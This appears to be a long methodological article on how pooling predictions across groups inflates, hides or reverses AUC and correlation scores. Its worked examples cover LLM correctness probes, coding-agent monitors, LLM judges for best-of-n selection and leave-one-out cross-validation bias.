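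| Tokens read | Pooled AUC | AUC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The 95% interval for 0.496 is 0.466 to 0.527, and none of the ten points Bulut tested between 4 and 512 tokens was distinguishable from chance. The average weights each problem by its number of failures, as Bulut specified in advance. Weighting by pairs, as the formula requires, gives 0.515 after four tokens, which is also consistent with chance.

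The pooled column uses eight attempts at each of the 128 problems, while the within-problem column uses all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. Those 22 problems account for 94% of the failures, so leaving out the others is unlikely to hide much.

The scores in the left-hand column get worse as the attempt goes on, which is odd for a probe that is supposed to detect how the attempt is going. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states after four tokens still contain some information about the question, including how hard it is, and that this information fades as the model writes.

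### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how high an AUC problem difficulty alone could produce by scoring each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right. This score uses neither the question nor the text of the attempt. Its AUC was 0.873 on 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to compare with. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by another model, its AUC was 0.917. Published probes of hidden states have AUCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

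Leaving out the attempt's own result makes wrong attempts score higher than right ones within a problem. If a model gets three of four attempts right, two of the other three are right for each right attempt, but all three are right for the wrong attempt, which therefore gets the highest score. The same happens in every problem with mixed results, so the score's within-problem AUC is exactly 0. This is an artifact of the calculation, and the proper reference for a score with no information about single attempts is still 0.5.

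### What signal was left within problems

A probe trained on many problems is likely to learn how difficult each problem is and may miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut ran two further checks for such a signal after finishing the planned analyses.

For one of them, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of its attempts, which removes most of what identifies the problem, and trained a new probe on the rest. This probe was still at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

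For the other, Bulut fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems. Three problems had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens, but they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning. In the third, failures and successes were similar in length but differed in content from early on. With 22 probes, some high AUCs will arise by luck. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the best single-problem AUC sometimes reached 0.76, so the lowest of the three results is much less convincing than the highest.

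The study has other limitations. Bulut recovered the hidden states with a compressed copy of the model, whose top-ranked token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. The within-problem test covers only mathematics and one fairly small model. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. Bulut doesn't claim to overturn any particular published number, and says that probes at other positions, such as just after an intermediate answer, might do better.

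At least one other result is positive. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a hidden-state signal that still distinguishes between two answers to the same question. Across questions, however, the hidden states did not beat every method that read only the visible text. The early signal therefore probably varies between models, and a pooled AUC does not help identify which models have it.

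### Pooling can reverse a comparison of methods

Pooling can inflate some methods' scores more than others and change their order, even when the methods score the same cases. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) found this in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, which compares ways of estimating confidence in answers from models that handle text, images, audio and video. The share of right answers ranges from about 40% on one of the benchmark's four parts to over 80% on another.

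| Method | Model answering | Pooled AUC | Average of the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the sampled answers | Gemini | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Match between reasoning and media | Gemini | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| Model's own stated confidence | MiniCPM | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Combined score | MiniCPM | 0.650 | 0.660 |

For both models, the method with the highest pooled AUC does not have the highest unweighted average of the AUCs from each part. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that a model's stated confidence, for example, is higher on the parts where the model does well. This raises the pooled AUC even if confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones within a part. The researchers therefore use the unweighted average instead of the pooled AUC to summarize results in their main tables.

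They still pool the data for confidence intervals and some head-to-head comparisons, because they argue that the between-part component is common to both methods and largely cancels out. The reversals in their own results suggest that this is often untrue. The average also has a weakness, because it gives a part with 250 questions as much weight as one with 1,480. The leads of 0.008 and 0.004 in the last column are too small to show which method is better.

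### Two controls: a group-only baseline and evaluation within groups

A group-only baseline gives every case in a group the same score, so its within-group AUC is 0.5. Any pooled AUC above 0.5 therefore comes from differences between groups.

The baseline can use each group's actual base rate, as in the three-group example. This shows how much of a pooled AUC could come from group differences, but a useful predictor doesn't have to beat it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each of 80,036 coding-agent runs by how often the same model failed the same task, and got a pooled AUC of 0.945. A monitor given the first 20 turns of a run got only 0.746, on the runs that lasted that long. Within tasks, though, the monitor had an AUC of 0.653 and the baseline 0.5, so only the monitor had any information about the run itself.

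A baseline can also predict each group's level from facts available beforehand, such as the text of a question. The tester fits it on the same training groups as the full predictor, then checks whether adding information about the individual case improves the AUC. When each group has only one case, this is the only control available. Bulut did this in a separate experiment on 89 math problems and two small models. The baseline used the problem's topic, its official difficulty level, simple counts from its text and which model was used. Its AUC on held-out problems was 0.83, and adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so Bulut detected no gain, but could easily have missed a useful one with only 33 test attempts.

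If the baseline captures difficulty poorly, a predictor can improve on it just by capturing difficulty better, which limits what this comparison can show. Bulut acknowledges that a probe applied before the model starts writing would have been a stronger baseline than counts from the text.

Within-group evaluation avoids this problem by comparing only cases that share a group. The tester takes the same held-out predictions, computes the AUC in every group that has both outcomes, and averages the results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single runs, and they test whether the result could be due to chance by shuffling the outcomes inside each group, which keeps every group's base rate fixed.

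This control needs several cases per group, and it leaves out groups with only one outcome. The remaining groups tend to be of middling difficulty, which by itself can widen the gap between the two kinds of AUC. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model's certainty about each next token predicts whether its answer is right. The AUC was 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions. The pooled AUC was 0.799 because 99% of the pairs came from different questions. They also measured how well average certainty ranked whole questions by the model's success rate, and the score fell from 0.740 on all the questions to 0.666 on those with both right and wrong answers. Part of the advantage of between-question ranking therefore came from questions that a model always or never got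 right, which are easy to tell apart.

A tester can also group cases by something other than their source, such as how many of a model's sampled answers agree, a common measure of confidence. Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with the same level of agreement, to see what their own scores added to it. On visual questions answered by Gemini, the AUC of the score that matches reasoning to media fell from 0.732 to 0.575, so most of its apparent skill had come from the agreement between answers.

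### When the user wants a ranking between groups

Between-group ranking is useful when someone has to choose among groups. Zhou and colleagues use it to decide how many answers to generate for each question before taking a vote. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens is a fair guide to a question's difficulty, so their method generates fewer answers to questions that look easy. Certainty near the end of an answer better separates right from wrong answers to the same question, so they weight the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens. Together the two steps reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 answers, and generated less than a fifth as many tokens.

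The choice of AUC can matter a lot when predictions guide decisions about coding agents. An operator with a fixed budget can use predictions to choose which task to attempt next, which requires ranking tasks against each other, or to abort runs that look likely to fail, which requires ranking runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these policies by replaying recorded runs. In one collection, choosing tasks by estimated success rate and cost solved 162 tasks on a budget of two million tokens, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the policy was given each task's average cost in advance.

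Aborting runs did not help. In another collection, a policy that only aborted runs solved between 17 and 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, than one that chose its tasks. For aborting to be worth adding to task selection, a monitor would have needed a within-task AUC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million. The early monitors tested had within-task AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55, so a pooled AUC of 0.85 would have badly misled an operator deciding which runs to stop.

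Even for choosing between groups, a complicated predictor may add little to a group-only baseline. In a collection covering 17 models, predicting failure from the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at the task gave a pooled AUC of 0.894. Adding everything that could be read from the complete current run raised the AUC to 0.923. An operator with a record of past attempts can therefore rank runs almost as well without a monitor.

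## How intercept shifts between folds can hide a ranking that transfers

Pooling can also produce a low AUC for a predictor that ranks cases well within every new group. This happens because a different model scores each held-out group, and its scores for that group may be too high or too low overall. Some of these shifts arise by chance, but cross-validation itself causes others that lower the pooled AUC.

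### Why a group with many positives gets low scores

A model that learns little from a case's features can hardly do better than predict the share of positives in its training data. Parker and colleagues express this with Bayes' theorem, which on the log-odds scale gives

log-odds that a case is positive = evidence from its features + log-odds of the base rate

The model estimates the last term from its training data, either explicitly or through its intercept (the constant in a linear model). In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) write the score of case i as f(i) = g(i) + c, where c doesn't depend on the case. If one model scores both cases in a pair, c cancels out, but if two models score them, the difference between their values of c can decide which case ranks higher.

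The training base rate depends on which cases the tester leaves out. With K folds of equal size, an overall base rate of μ and a base rate of μₖ in the held-out fold, it is

(Kμ − μₖ) / (K − 1)

The training base rate falls as μₖ rises, so its correlation with the test base rate across folds is exactly −1. Leaving out a group with many positives lowers the training base rate, so the model gives that group low scores. A group with few positives gets high scores for the same reason.

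### An example with two groups

Suppose group A has 80 positives and 20 negatives, while group B has 20 positives and 80 negatives. Each model trains on one group and scores the other. Without features, a model can only predict the base rate of its training group, so every case in A gets a score of 0.20 and every case in B gets 0.80.

The fourth column below counts this predictor's points, with half a point for a tie. The last column is for a predictor that has useful features and an AUC of 0.80 within each group, but still scores every member of A lower than every member of B.

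| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Points, no features | Points, within-group AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1,600 | 800 | 1,280 |
| B | B | 1,600 | 800 | 1,280 |
| A | B | 6,400 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| All | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,960 |

The predictor without features has an AUC of 0.50 in each group, but its pooled AUC is 0.20, because most of the positives are in A and rank below all the negatives in B. The useful predictor has a pooled AUC of about 0.30. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the predictor ranks new cases backwards, although it ranks them well within each group.

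The pooled AUC can take very different values for the same ranking inside the groups, depending on the level of each group's scores:

| Level of the scores | Pooled AUC, no features | Pooled AUC, within-group AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group at the other group's base rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both groups at the same level | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Each group at its own base rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first and last rows apply when the gap between the groups is larger than the spread of scores within each group. The middle row applies when positives have the same score distribution in both groups, and negatives do too. The 0.80 in the last row is the group-only baseline. Between-group pairs raise this baseline by as much as they lower the cross-validation score in the first row.

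The scores of real positives and negatives usually overlap more. Suppose their log-odds scores follow bell curves of equal width and would be calibrated if the model had the right base rate. If the within-group AUC is 0.80, base rates of 20% and 80% shift the groups apart by 2.8 on the log-odds scale. The pooled AUC is then 0.43, which is better than 0.30 but still looks worse than guessing.

Adding groups brings the pooled AUC closer to the within-group AUC only if the predictor has some signal. With ten groups like A and ten like B, leaving out one group changes the training base rate only to 48.4% or 51.6%. Under the same assumptions, the predictor with a within-group AUC of 0.80 has a pooled AUC of 0.79. The predictor without features still gets exactly 0.20, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and that order is still wrong. This source of error is therefore most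 serious when there are few groups or the signal is weak.

Scores from different folds' models can also be shifted relative to each other when the training base rates match. Forman and Scholz give a text classification example with four folds that have practically the same share of positives. When they plotted the true positive rate against the threshold, the curves for two folds lined up, but the other two were shifted far to the side. The merged AUC was only 0.80, although the shifts did not change the ranking within any fold. Parker and colleagues point out that such random differences pull the pooled AUC toward 0.5, while the base-rate effect pulls it toward 0.

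### Leave-one-out: every fold is a single case

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is one case. Researchers with little data often choose it because every model trains on nearly all the cases. An AUC compares pairs of cases, and a fold with one case has no pairs, so they have to pool the predictions from all folds to compute it.

With N cases, leaving out a case whose outcome is y (1 if positive, 0 if negative) gives a training base rate of

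(Nμ − y) / (N − 1)

If 50 of 100 cases are positive, the training base rate is 49/99, or 49.5%, when the tester leaves out a positive case and 50/99, or 50.5%, when the tester leaves out a negative one. Although the difference is small, a model that predicts its training base rate ranks every positive below every negative, which gives an AUC of 0. Bulut's leave-one-out success rate had an AUC of 0 within problems for the same reason.

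*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, *Science Advances*, 2025) reverses the effect with a dummy predictor that ignores the features and returns the negative of its training base rate. This predictor gets an AUC of 1 on any dataset because the training data reveal the outcome of the case left out.

Ordinary models tend to predict values close to the training base rate, so the effect usually lowers their AUC. Austin and colleagues generated random features and random outcomes, so a fair test should give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a method that copies the outcomes of the five most similar cases both averaged 0.48, so the problem is much worse for some methods than others.

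The logistic regression used regularization, which penalizes large feature weights. A heavier penalty gives the intercept more influence on the order of the scores. On random data, the AUC was 0 with heavy penalties and 0.48 with the lightest.

Parker and colleagues described the problem in 2007, in work on predicting disease from gene activity. With ten-fold cross-validation on 30 simulated cases and no real signal, the pooled AUC could fall below 0.3, while the average of the per-fold AUCs stayed at 0.5. A classifier that assigns each case to the nearest class average, and so doesn't use the base rate, showed no significant bias in their simulations. This is good evidence that the base-rate term causes the problem.

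They also used real data from 98 breast cancer patients. The pooled AUC was clearly lower with leave-one-out or with folds drawn without regard to outcome than with methods that kept the training base rate steady. When they shuffled the outcomes, leaving nothing to predict, one type of classifier scored so far below 0.5 that they warned against mistaking the result for a real signal.

### How much it matters on real data

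Austin and colleagues compared leave-one-out with a corrected version on 49 public datasets, each reduced to 50 random cases. The median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with the correction. Some datasets had an AUC of 0 before the correction, but none was below 0.4 after it. The reason to trust the correction is that it gives the correct AUC of 0.5 on random data. A higher AUC alone would not show that it is more accurate.

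The effect was smaller in re-analyses of three published medical studies. The AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.697 for preterm birth and from 0.817 to 0.833 for complications of immunotherapy. For chronic fatigue syndrome, it rose from 0.818 to 0.824 with one method and from 0.796 to 0.817 with another. These models had real predictive signal, so the base-rate term influenced their rankings less.

Even a small bias can affect which model a researcher chooses. In the immunotherapy data, leave-one-out favored a penalty at least 10,000 times weaker than the corrected version did. In simulations, tuning the penalty in inner folds didn't fix the problem when the outer test was ordinary leave-one-out. Parker and colleagues also found that the bias could reverse the order of two classifiers.

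Some researchers now warn readers about this. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), whose smallest analysis has 39 samples, uses leave-one-out only as a secondary check and explains why the resulting AUCs may fall below 0.5. In *Recent paper*, a discussion of the work by Austin and colleagues on the forum for the statistics software Stan, someone replied that the problem has long been known and that the bias is smaller for the log score, which rates each predicted probability directly. Changing a probability from 0.505 to 0.495 barely affects a log score, but it can reverse the order of two cases.

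### Four remedies when cases are independent

The simplest remedy, which Parker and colleagues recommend, is to average the per-fold AUCs. The constant c then cancels out of every comparison. Every fold needs both positives and negatives, so there can be no more folds than cases in the rarer class, and leave-one-out is impossible.

Stratification keeps the training base rate constant by giving every fold the same share of positives, but it has to be exact. With folds of five and a base rate of 20%, each fold gets one positive, and Austin and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.5 on random data. With a base rate of 10%, the folds can't all be alike, and the average was below 0.45. Parker and colleagues also found some bias with ten stratified folds of three cases, which can't each be half positive.

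Rebalancing changes the training sets instead of the folds. In rebalanced leave-one-out, which Austin and colleagues used for their correction, the tester removes the test case and one random case with the opposite outcome from the training set. If 50 of 100 cases are positive, every model trains on 49 positives and 49 negatives. The dummy predictor's AUC falls from 1 to 0.5, and logistic regression on random data also averages about 0.5. Each model trains on one fewer case than in ordinary leave-one-out. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same procedure as "balanced" leave-one-out, along with a version for larger folds that removes at most one case of each class.

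Austin and colleagues advise against rescaling the scores afterward, for example by adjusting each one for the average outcome in its training data. In some of their tests, rescaling made performance look better than it was, notably for methods that rely on a few similar cases.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation follows the definition of AUC directly. The tester leaves out one positive and one negative case, trains one model on all the others and uses it to score both. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the positive case gets the higher score. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, this requires training 2,500 models instead of the 100 for leave-one-out, although Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011) note in *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* that much faster calculations exist for some linear methods. In their simulations, leave-pair-out estimates were almost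 unbiased and varied no more than those of the best alternatives.

Montoya Perez and colleagues confirmed this with simulated datasets of 30 cases. When the data had no signal, the leave-one-out AUC estimate for a regularized linear model was clearly too low with 10 features, though not with 1,000, while the leave-pair-out estimate was close to correct with both. They got similar results with small image elements from prostate scans of 20 patients. That experiment drew 30 elements at a time without keeping each patient's elements together, so it provides evidence about estimating an AUC but not about transfer to new patients.

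Drawing an ROC curve (the curve whose area is the AUC) requires a single ranking of all the cases, which leave-pair-out doesn't produce. Montoya Perez and colleagues therefore extend it into a tournament. They leave out every pair, including pairs in which both cases have the same outcome, and rank the cases by how many comparisons each one wins. If small changes in the training data alter the model a lot, the results can be circular, with case 1 beating case 2, case 2 beating case 3 and case 3 beating case 1. They suggest checking that the tournament's AUC agrees with the ordinary leave-pair-out AUC before using the curve.

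### Which remedies work when folds are whole groups

Averaging works as is if the groups contain both outcomes, but many groups don't. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, follows Fomin's design of holding out whole datasets. Only 7 of its 29 datasets contain both outcomes, so it averages AUC over those 7 and uses accuracy at a fixed threshold to assess the probes on all 29.

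Exact stratification is usually impossible when each fold is one group, because the tester can't choose the share of positives in a hospital or a benchmark. With many small groups, the tester can stratify at least approximately by putting several whole groups in each fold so that every fold has a similar mix of outcomes.

The tester can still rebalance the training data with any groups that have both outcomes, but this can mean discarding many cases. In the example with groups A and B, the tester could cut each training set to 20 positives and 20 negatives. Both models would then learn a base rate of 50%, and the predictor without features would get a pooled AUC of 0.50, but each model would lose 60 of its 100 training cases. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome keeps all the cases, but it works only if the tester calculates the weights separately for each training set. Parker and colleagues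 used weights based on the whole dataset, and their error rates were still biased.

Leave-pair-out also extends to groups. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026) applies it to patients with several measurements each, leaving out all measurements from one patient with the condition and one without. For groups with mixed outcomes, a tester could leave out two groups at a time and compare the positives in one with the negatives in the other. This requires at least three groups, and testing every pair of 20 groups requires 190 models. It also leaves less training data, which matters when there are few groups.

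Except for averaging, these remedies correct only for differences between the fitted models. A single model can still give scores that are too high in one new hospital and too low in another, for example because the hospitals record severity of illness differently. This is a real weakness if doctors will rank patients from both hospitals in one list, though a tester can often correct it by re-estimating the intercept in each hospital.

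### Eye-tracking data: the two scores nearly agree

Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) show in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* that balanced folds can work well when there are many groups. They trained classifiers on summaries of scanpaths (the sequences of points at which people look) for 13 problems, such as telling native from non-native readers of English. They split the data into ten folds, keeping each participant's data in a single fold.

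Each participant is either a native reader or not, so the AUC for that problem can't be computed within a single participant. Mozaffari and Nadi instead computed it from pairs within the same fold. Such a pair can involve two participants, but the same model scores both. They weighted each fold by its number of pairs and gave every fold a similar mix of native and non-native readers.

To find the score expected from chance alone, they shuffled the labels between participants 1,000 times. For the 66 native and 29 non-native readers, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds, and balancing the folds raised it to between 0.48 and 0.49. The within-fold AUC averaged between 0.49 and 0.51 on every problem where shuffling removed all the signal.

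Simulations without any signal showed the same pattern. With unbalanced folds, the pooled AUC averaged 0.43 to 0.44 when each participant had only one label, and 0.39 when one class was also much rarer. It averaged 0.49 to 0.50 when each participant had cases of both classes, so that leaving one participant out hardly changed the training base rate.

In their main analysis, Mozaffari and Nadi destroyed one property of the scanpaths, such as the order of the points, retrained the classifier, and measured how much the AUC changed. They did this with both kinds of AUC, using balanced folds each time. Across 565 comparisons, the two estimates of the change differed by a median of 0.002 and never by more than 0.051. The pooled AUC had confidence intervals about 10% narrower. Pooling is therefore not always harmful, but this result depends on having enough participants to balance the folds, so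 it gives little evidence that pooling is safe for five hospitals with very different base rates.

An AUC can fall below 0.5 even without pooling. One of the 13 problems was to separate programmers who rated their expertise as high from those who rated it as low or none. Nine of the ten feature sets had an AUC below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.26, even though the AUC was computed within folds and the folds were balanced. Shuffled labels gave an average AUC of 0.49 to 0.50, so the scoring method didn't cause the low values. Mozaffari and Nadi cite a small-sample effect in which a classifier fits noise that happens to run the other way in the held-out cases, but they found no definite cause and drew no conclusion from the 65 participants. A pooled AUC below 0.5 therefore suggests an intercept shift only if the AUCs within folds or groups are clearly higher.

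## Correlation and R² across groups: LLM judges, benchmarks and baselines

The AUC needs a yes-or-no outcome. For a graded outcome, such as a quality rating or a test score, researchers usually report R² or the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Pooling can inflate, hide or reverse a correlation, much as it can distort an AUC. R² also depends on the baseline the predictor is compared with, and the choice of baseline can change its sign.

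### Splitting a correlation into two parts

An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' answers. Suppose a judge scores several answers to each of many prompts, and people rate the same answers. Every judge score is the average score for its prompt plus a deviation from that average, and every human rating splits in the same way. The deviations add up to zero within each prompt, so

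total covariance = covariance of the group averages + average covariance inside groups

Dividing by the standard deviations of the scores and the ratings gives

pooled r = r_between × √(B₁ × B₂) + r_within × √(W₁ × W₂)

Here r_between is the correlation of the group averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. B₁ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups, and W₁ = 1 − B₁ is the share within groups. B₂ and W₂ are the same shares for the ratings. This split weights its two parts by variance, while the AUC split weights them by numbers of pairs.

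If half of the variance is between groups for both the scores and the ratings, each part has a weight of 0.5. The pooled correlation can then be large, absent or reversed compared with the correlation inside groups:

| r_between | r_within | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.20 |

A tester can get the within-group correlation by subtracting each group's averages and correlating what is left. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) does this with 16 attempts by a model at each question, comparing features of the written reasoning with whether the answer was right. If hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, subtracting each question's averages removes that link. As with the AUC, questions that the model always or never gets right drop out. All three features tested were still correlated with correctness within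 questions, most strongly the share of failed steps.

### A judge with a correlation of 0.47 and a fifth of the possible gain

In best-of-n selection, a system generates several answers to a prompt and uses the one that a judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from closely related Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference quality scores that came with the data.

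The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.30). Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt part of the pooled correlation is therefore

0.267 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have better answers on average, which doesn't help choose among answers to the same prompt. If the variance shares stayed the same, a judge that scored at random within each prompt would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect correlation within prompts would reach only 0.63.

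Landesberg measures the benefit of using the judge by its recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

Suppose the four answers to a prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice gets 0.74 on average and the best choice gets 0.90, so a recovery of 21% means an average quality of about 0.78. GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

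Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% in the reference data. When it scored two answers differently, the better one got the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip reduces this to 55.2%. In an idealized case with bell-shaped scores and no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so it would have been about 27% here.

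The gap between the two correlations also appeared with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | r within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation ranks these judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation gives a slightly different order. The pooled correlation may therefore be a reasonable way to choose a judge for a given set of prompts, though five judges are little evidence. It is a poor guide to how much a judge will help on other data. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where all four answers came from the same model, another judge had a pooled correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%, though the pilot is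 too small to estimate recovery precisely.

Including the dataset's deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Recovery is therefore informative only if the test candidates resemble the ones the system will choose from.

The gap was smaller on 512 math problems with 32 answers each, where differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

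Recalibrating a judge's scores can improve the pooled correlation without improving its choices. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve from scores to quality for each of the five judges. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by only 0.3 percentage points, because it kept the answers in order.

### Does comparing answers in pairs help?

If the ties come from coarse scoring, asking the judge which of two answers is better might reveal preferences that its scores don't show. On 7,000 pairs, asking this way reduced GPT-5's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5's scores were tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 almost always chose one of the answers, and 78.5% of these choices were right.

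The 61.2% isn't directly comparable with the 21.0% from the main test, because it comes from choosing between two answers instead of four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The improvement over separate scoring is still informative because both methods judged the same pairs.

The evidence for pairwise judging is mixed when each prompt has four answers. Combining the available pairwise judgments raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts, but only 0.02% of these prompts had judgments for all six pairs. When Landesberg collected all six, pairwise judging lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. It also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far above the 21.0% in the main test that the two settings must differ in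 some important way. A team would need to test pairwise judging on its own task before relying on it.

The ties may arise mainly because GPT-5 gives most answers to a prompt one of a few similar scores. The number of score levels is a less likely main cause, since rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in one of Landesberg's simulations reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

### Pooling across languages

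*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) looked for signs that an input was worth passing from a cheap model to a more expensive one. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the test set had 9,000 examples in 15 African languages. Ogunade calculated several properties of the hidden states that models produce as they read each example, and correlated them with how much the expensive model raised the probability of the right answer.

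Angular dispersion measures how much the hidden states differ in direction. Effective rank measures roughly how many dimensions they use, and spectral concentration measures how much of their variation lies along a single dimension. All the correlations use ranks and control for the cheap model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the model splits words.

| Property | Share of variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
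|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 76% | 0.296 | 0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |
| Spectral concentration, layer 12 | 3% | 0.044 | 0.099 |

Someone choosing properties by their pooled correlations would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, although effective rank has the stronger relationship within languages. The correlation can also change sign. For a different outcome, whether the expensive model corrected or introduced a mistake, effective rank's correlation was 0.050 pooled and −0.027 within languages. This reversal is weak evidence because the −0.027 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

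The second column gives η², the variance of the language averages (weighted by the number of examples) divided by the total variance. Ogunade recommends reporting it alongside any pooled correlation across languages. Angular dispersion had the highest average η² and effective rank had the lowest in all three models whose hidden states Ogunade analyzed.

A high η² is a warning that pooling may distort a correlation, but it doesn't give the size of the error. Ogunade added the third model to test whether η² predicts how much pooling inflates a correlation. The relationship was strong in one model (0.92) but weak in the other two (0.13 each), and the 95% interval for all three together included zero. The table is consistent with this result. By the formula above, differences between language averages could move the correlation for effective rank only from −0.127 to about −0.05, so something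 else, perhaps the control variables, must explain the rest of the change to −0.009.

Even a reliable within-group correlation can be useless for a decision. The correlation of −0.127 was highly significant, but no signal Ogunade tried, alone or combined, beat sending every input to the expensive model. That policy was right 57.7% of the time, while the best method that sent only 60% of inputs to that model was right 54.5% of the time.

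A correlation between groups can also be the finding a researcher wants. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun et al., 2026) measured how much language models depend on their written reasoning by replacing one word of it with its opposite and recording how far the probability of the original answer fell. On questions that mainly test knowledge, the average drop was larger in languages where the models were less confident (a correlation of −0.97 across eight languages). Within a language, confidence and the size of the drop were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Across 216 combinations of measures and tasks, the average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

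Resck and colleagues argue that the two results don't conflict. If a model has learned less in Yoruba than in English, it has to rely on its reasoning more often in Yoruba, and this affects the language as a whole. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning could use the result to decide which languages to concentrate on, but not which answers within a language. The −0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only eight points, each an average that smooths out the variation between answers. Models gave usable reasoning and answers for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, so the Yoruba answers may not be typical.

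### Predicting whether a product change will help

A company can measure the effect of a change to an AI product offline, by scoring the old and new versions on an evaluation, or online, with an A/B test that gives each version to a random share of users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a team can skip the A/B test. Besides evidence that the evaluation agrees with human ratings of single answers, the team needs to know whether past changes that raised the evaluation score more also improved the online outcome more. Here each case is a change to the product, and the groups are kinds of change, such as prompt edits and swaps of the underlying model.

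Pooling these groups can make an evaluation look predictive even if it predicts nothing within each group. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of change, and within each kind the evaluation effect and the online effect are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. One kind lowers both measures by 3 on average, and the other raises both by 3. The covariance between groups is then 9 and the total variance of each measure is 10, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 and R² is 0.81. But if a team already knows which kind of change it is making, the evaluation doesn't help it predict the online effect.

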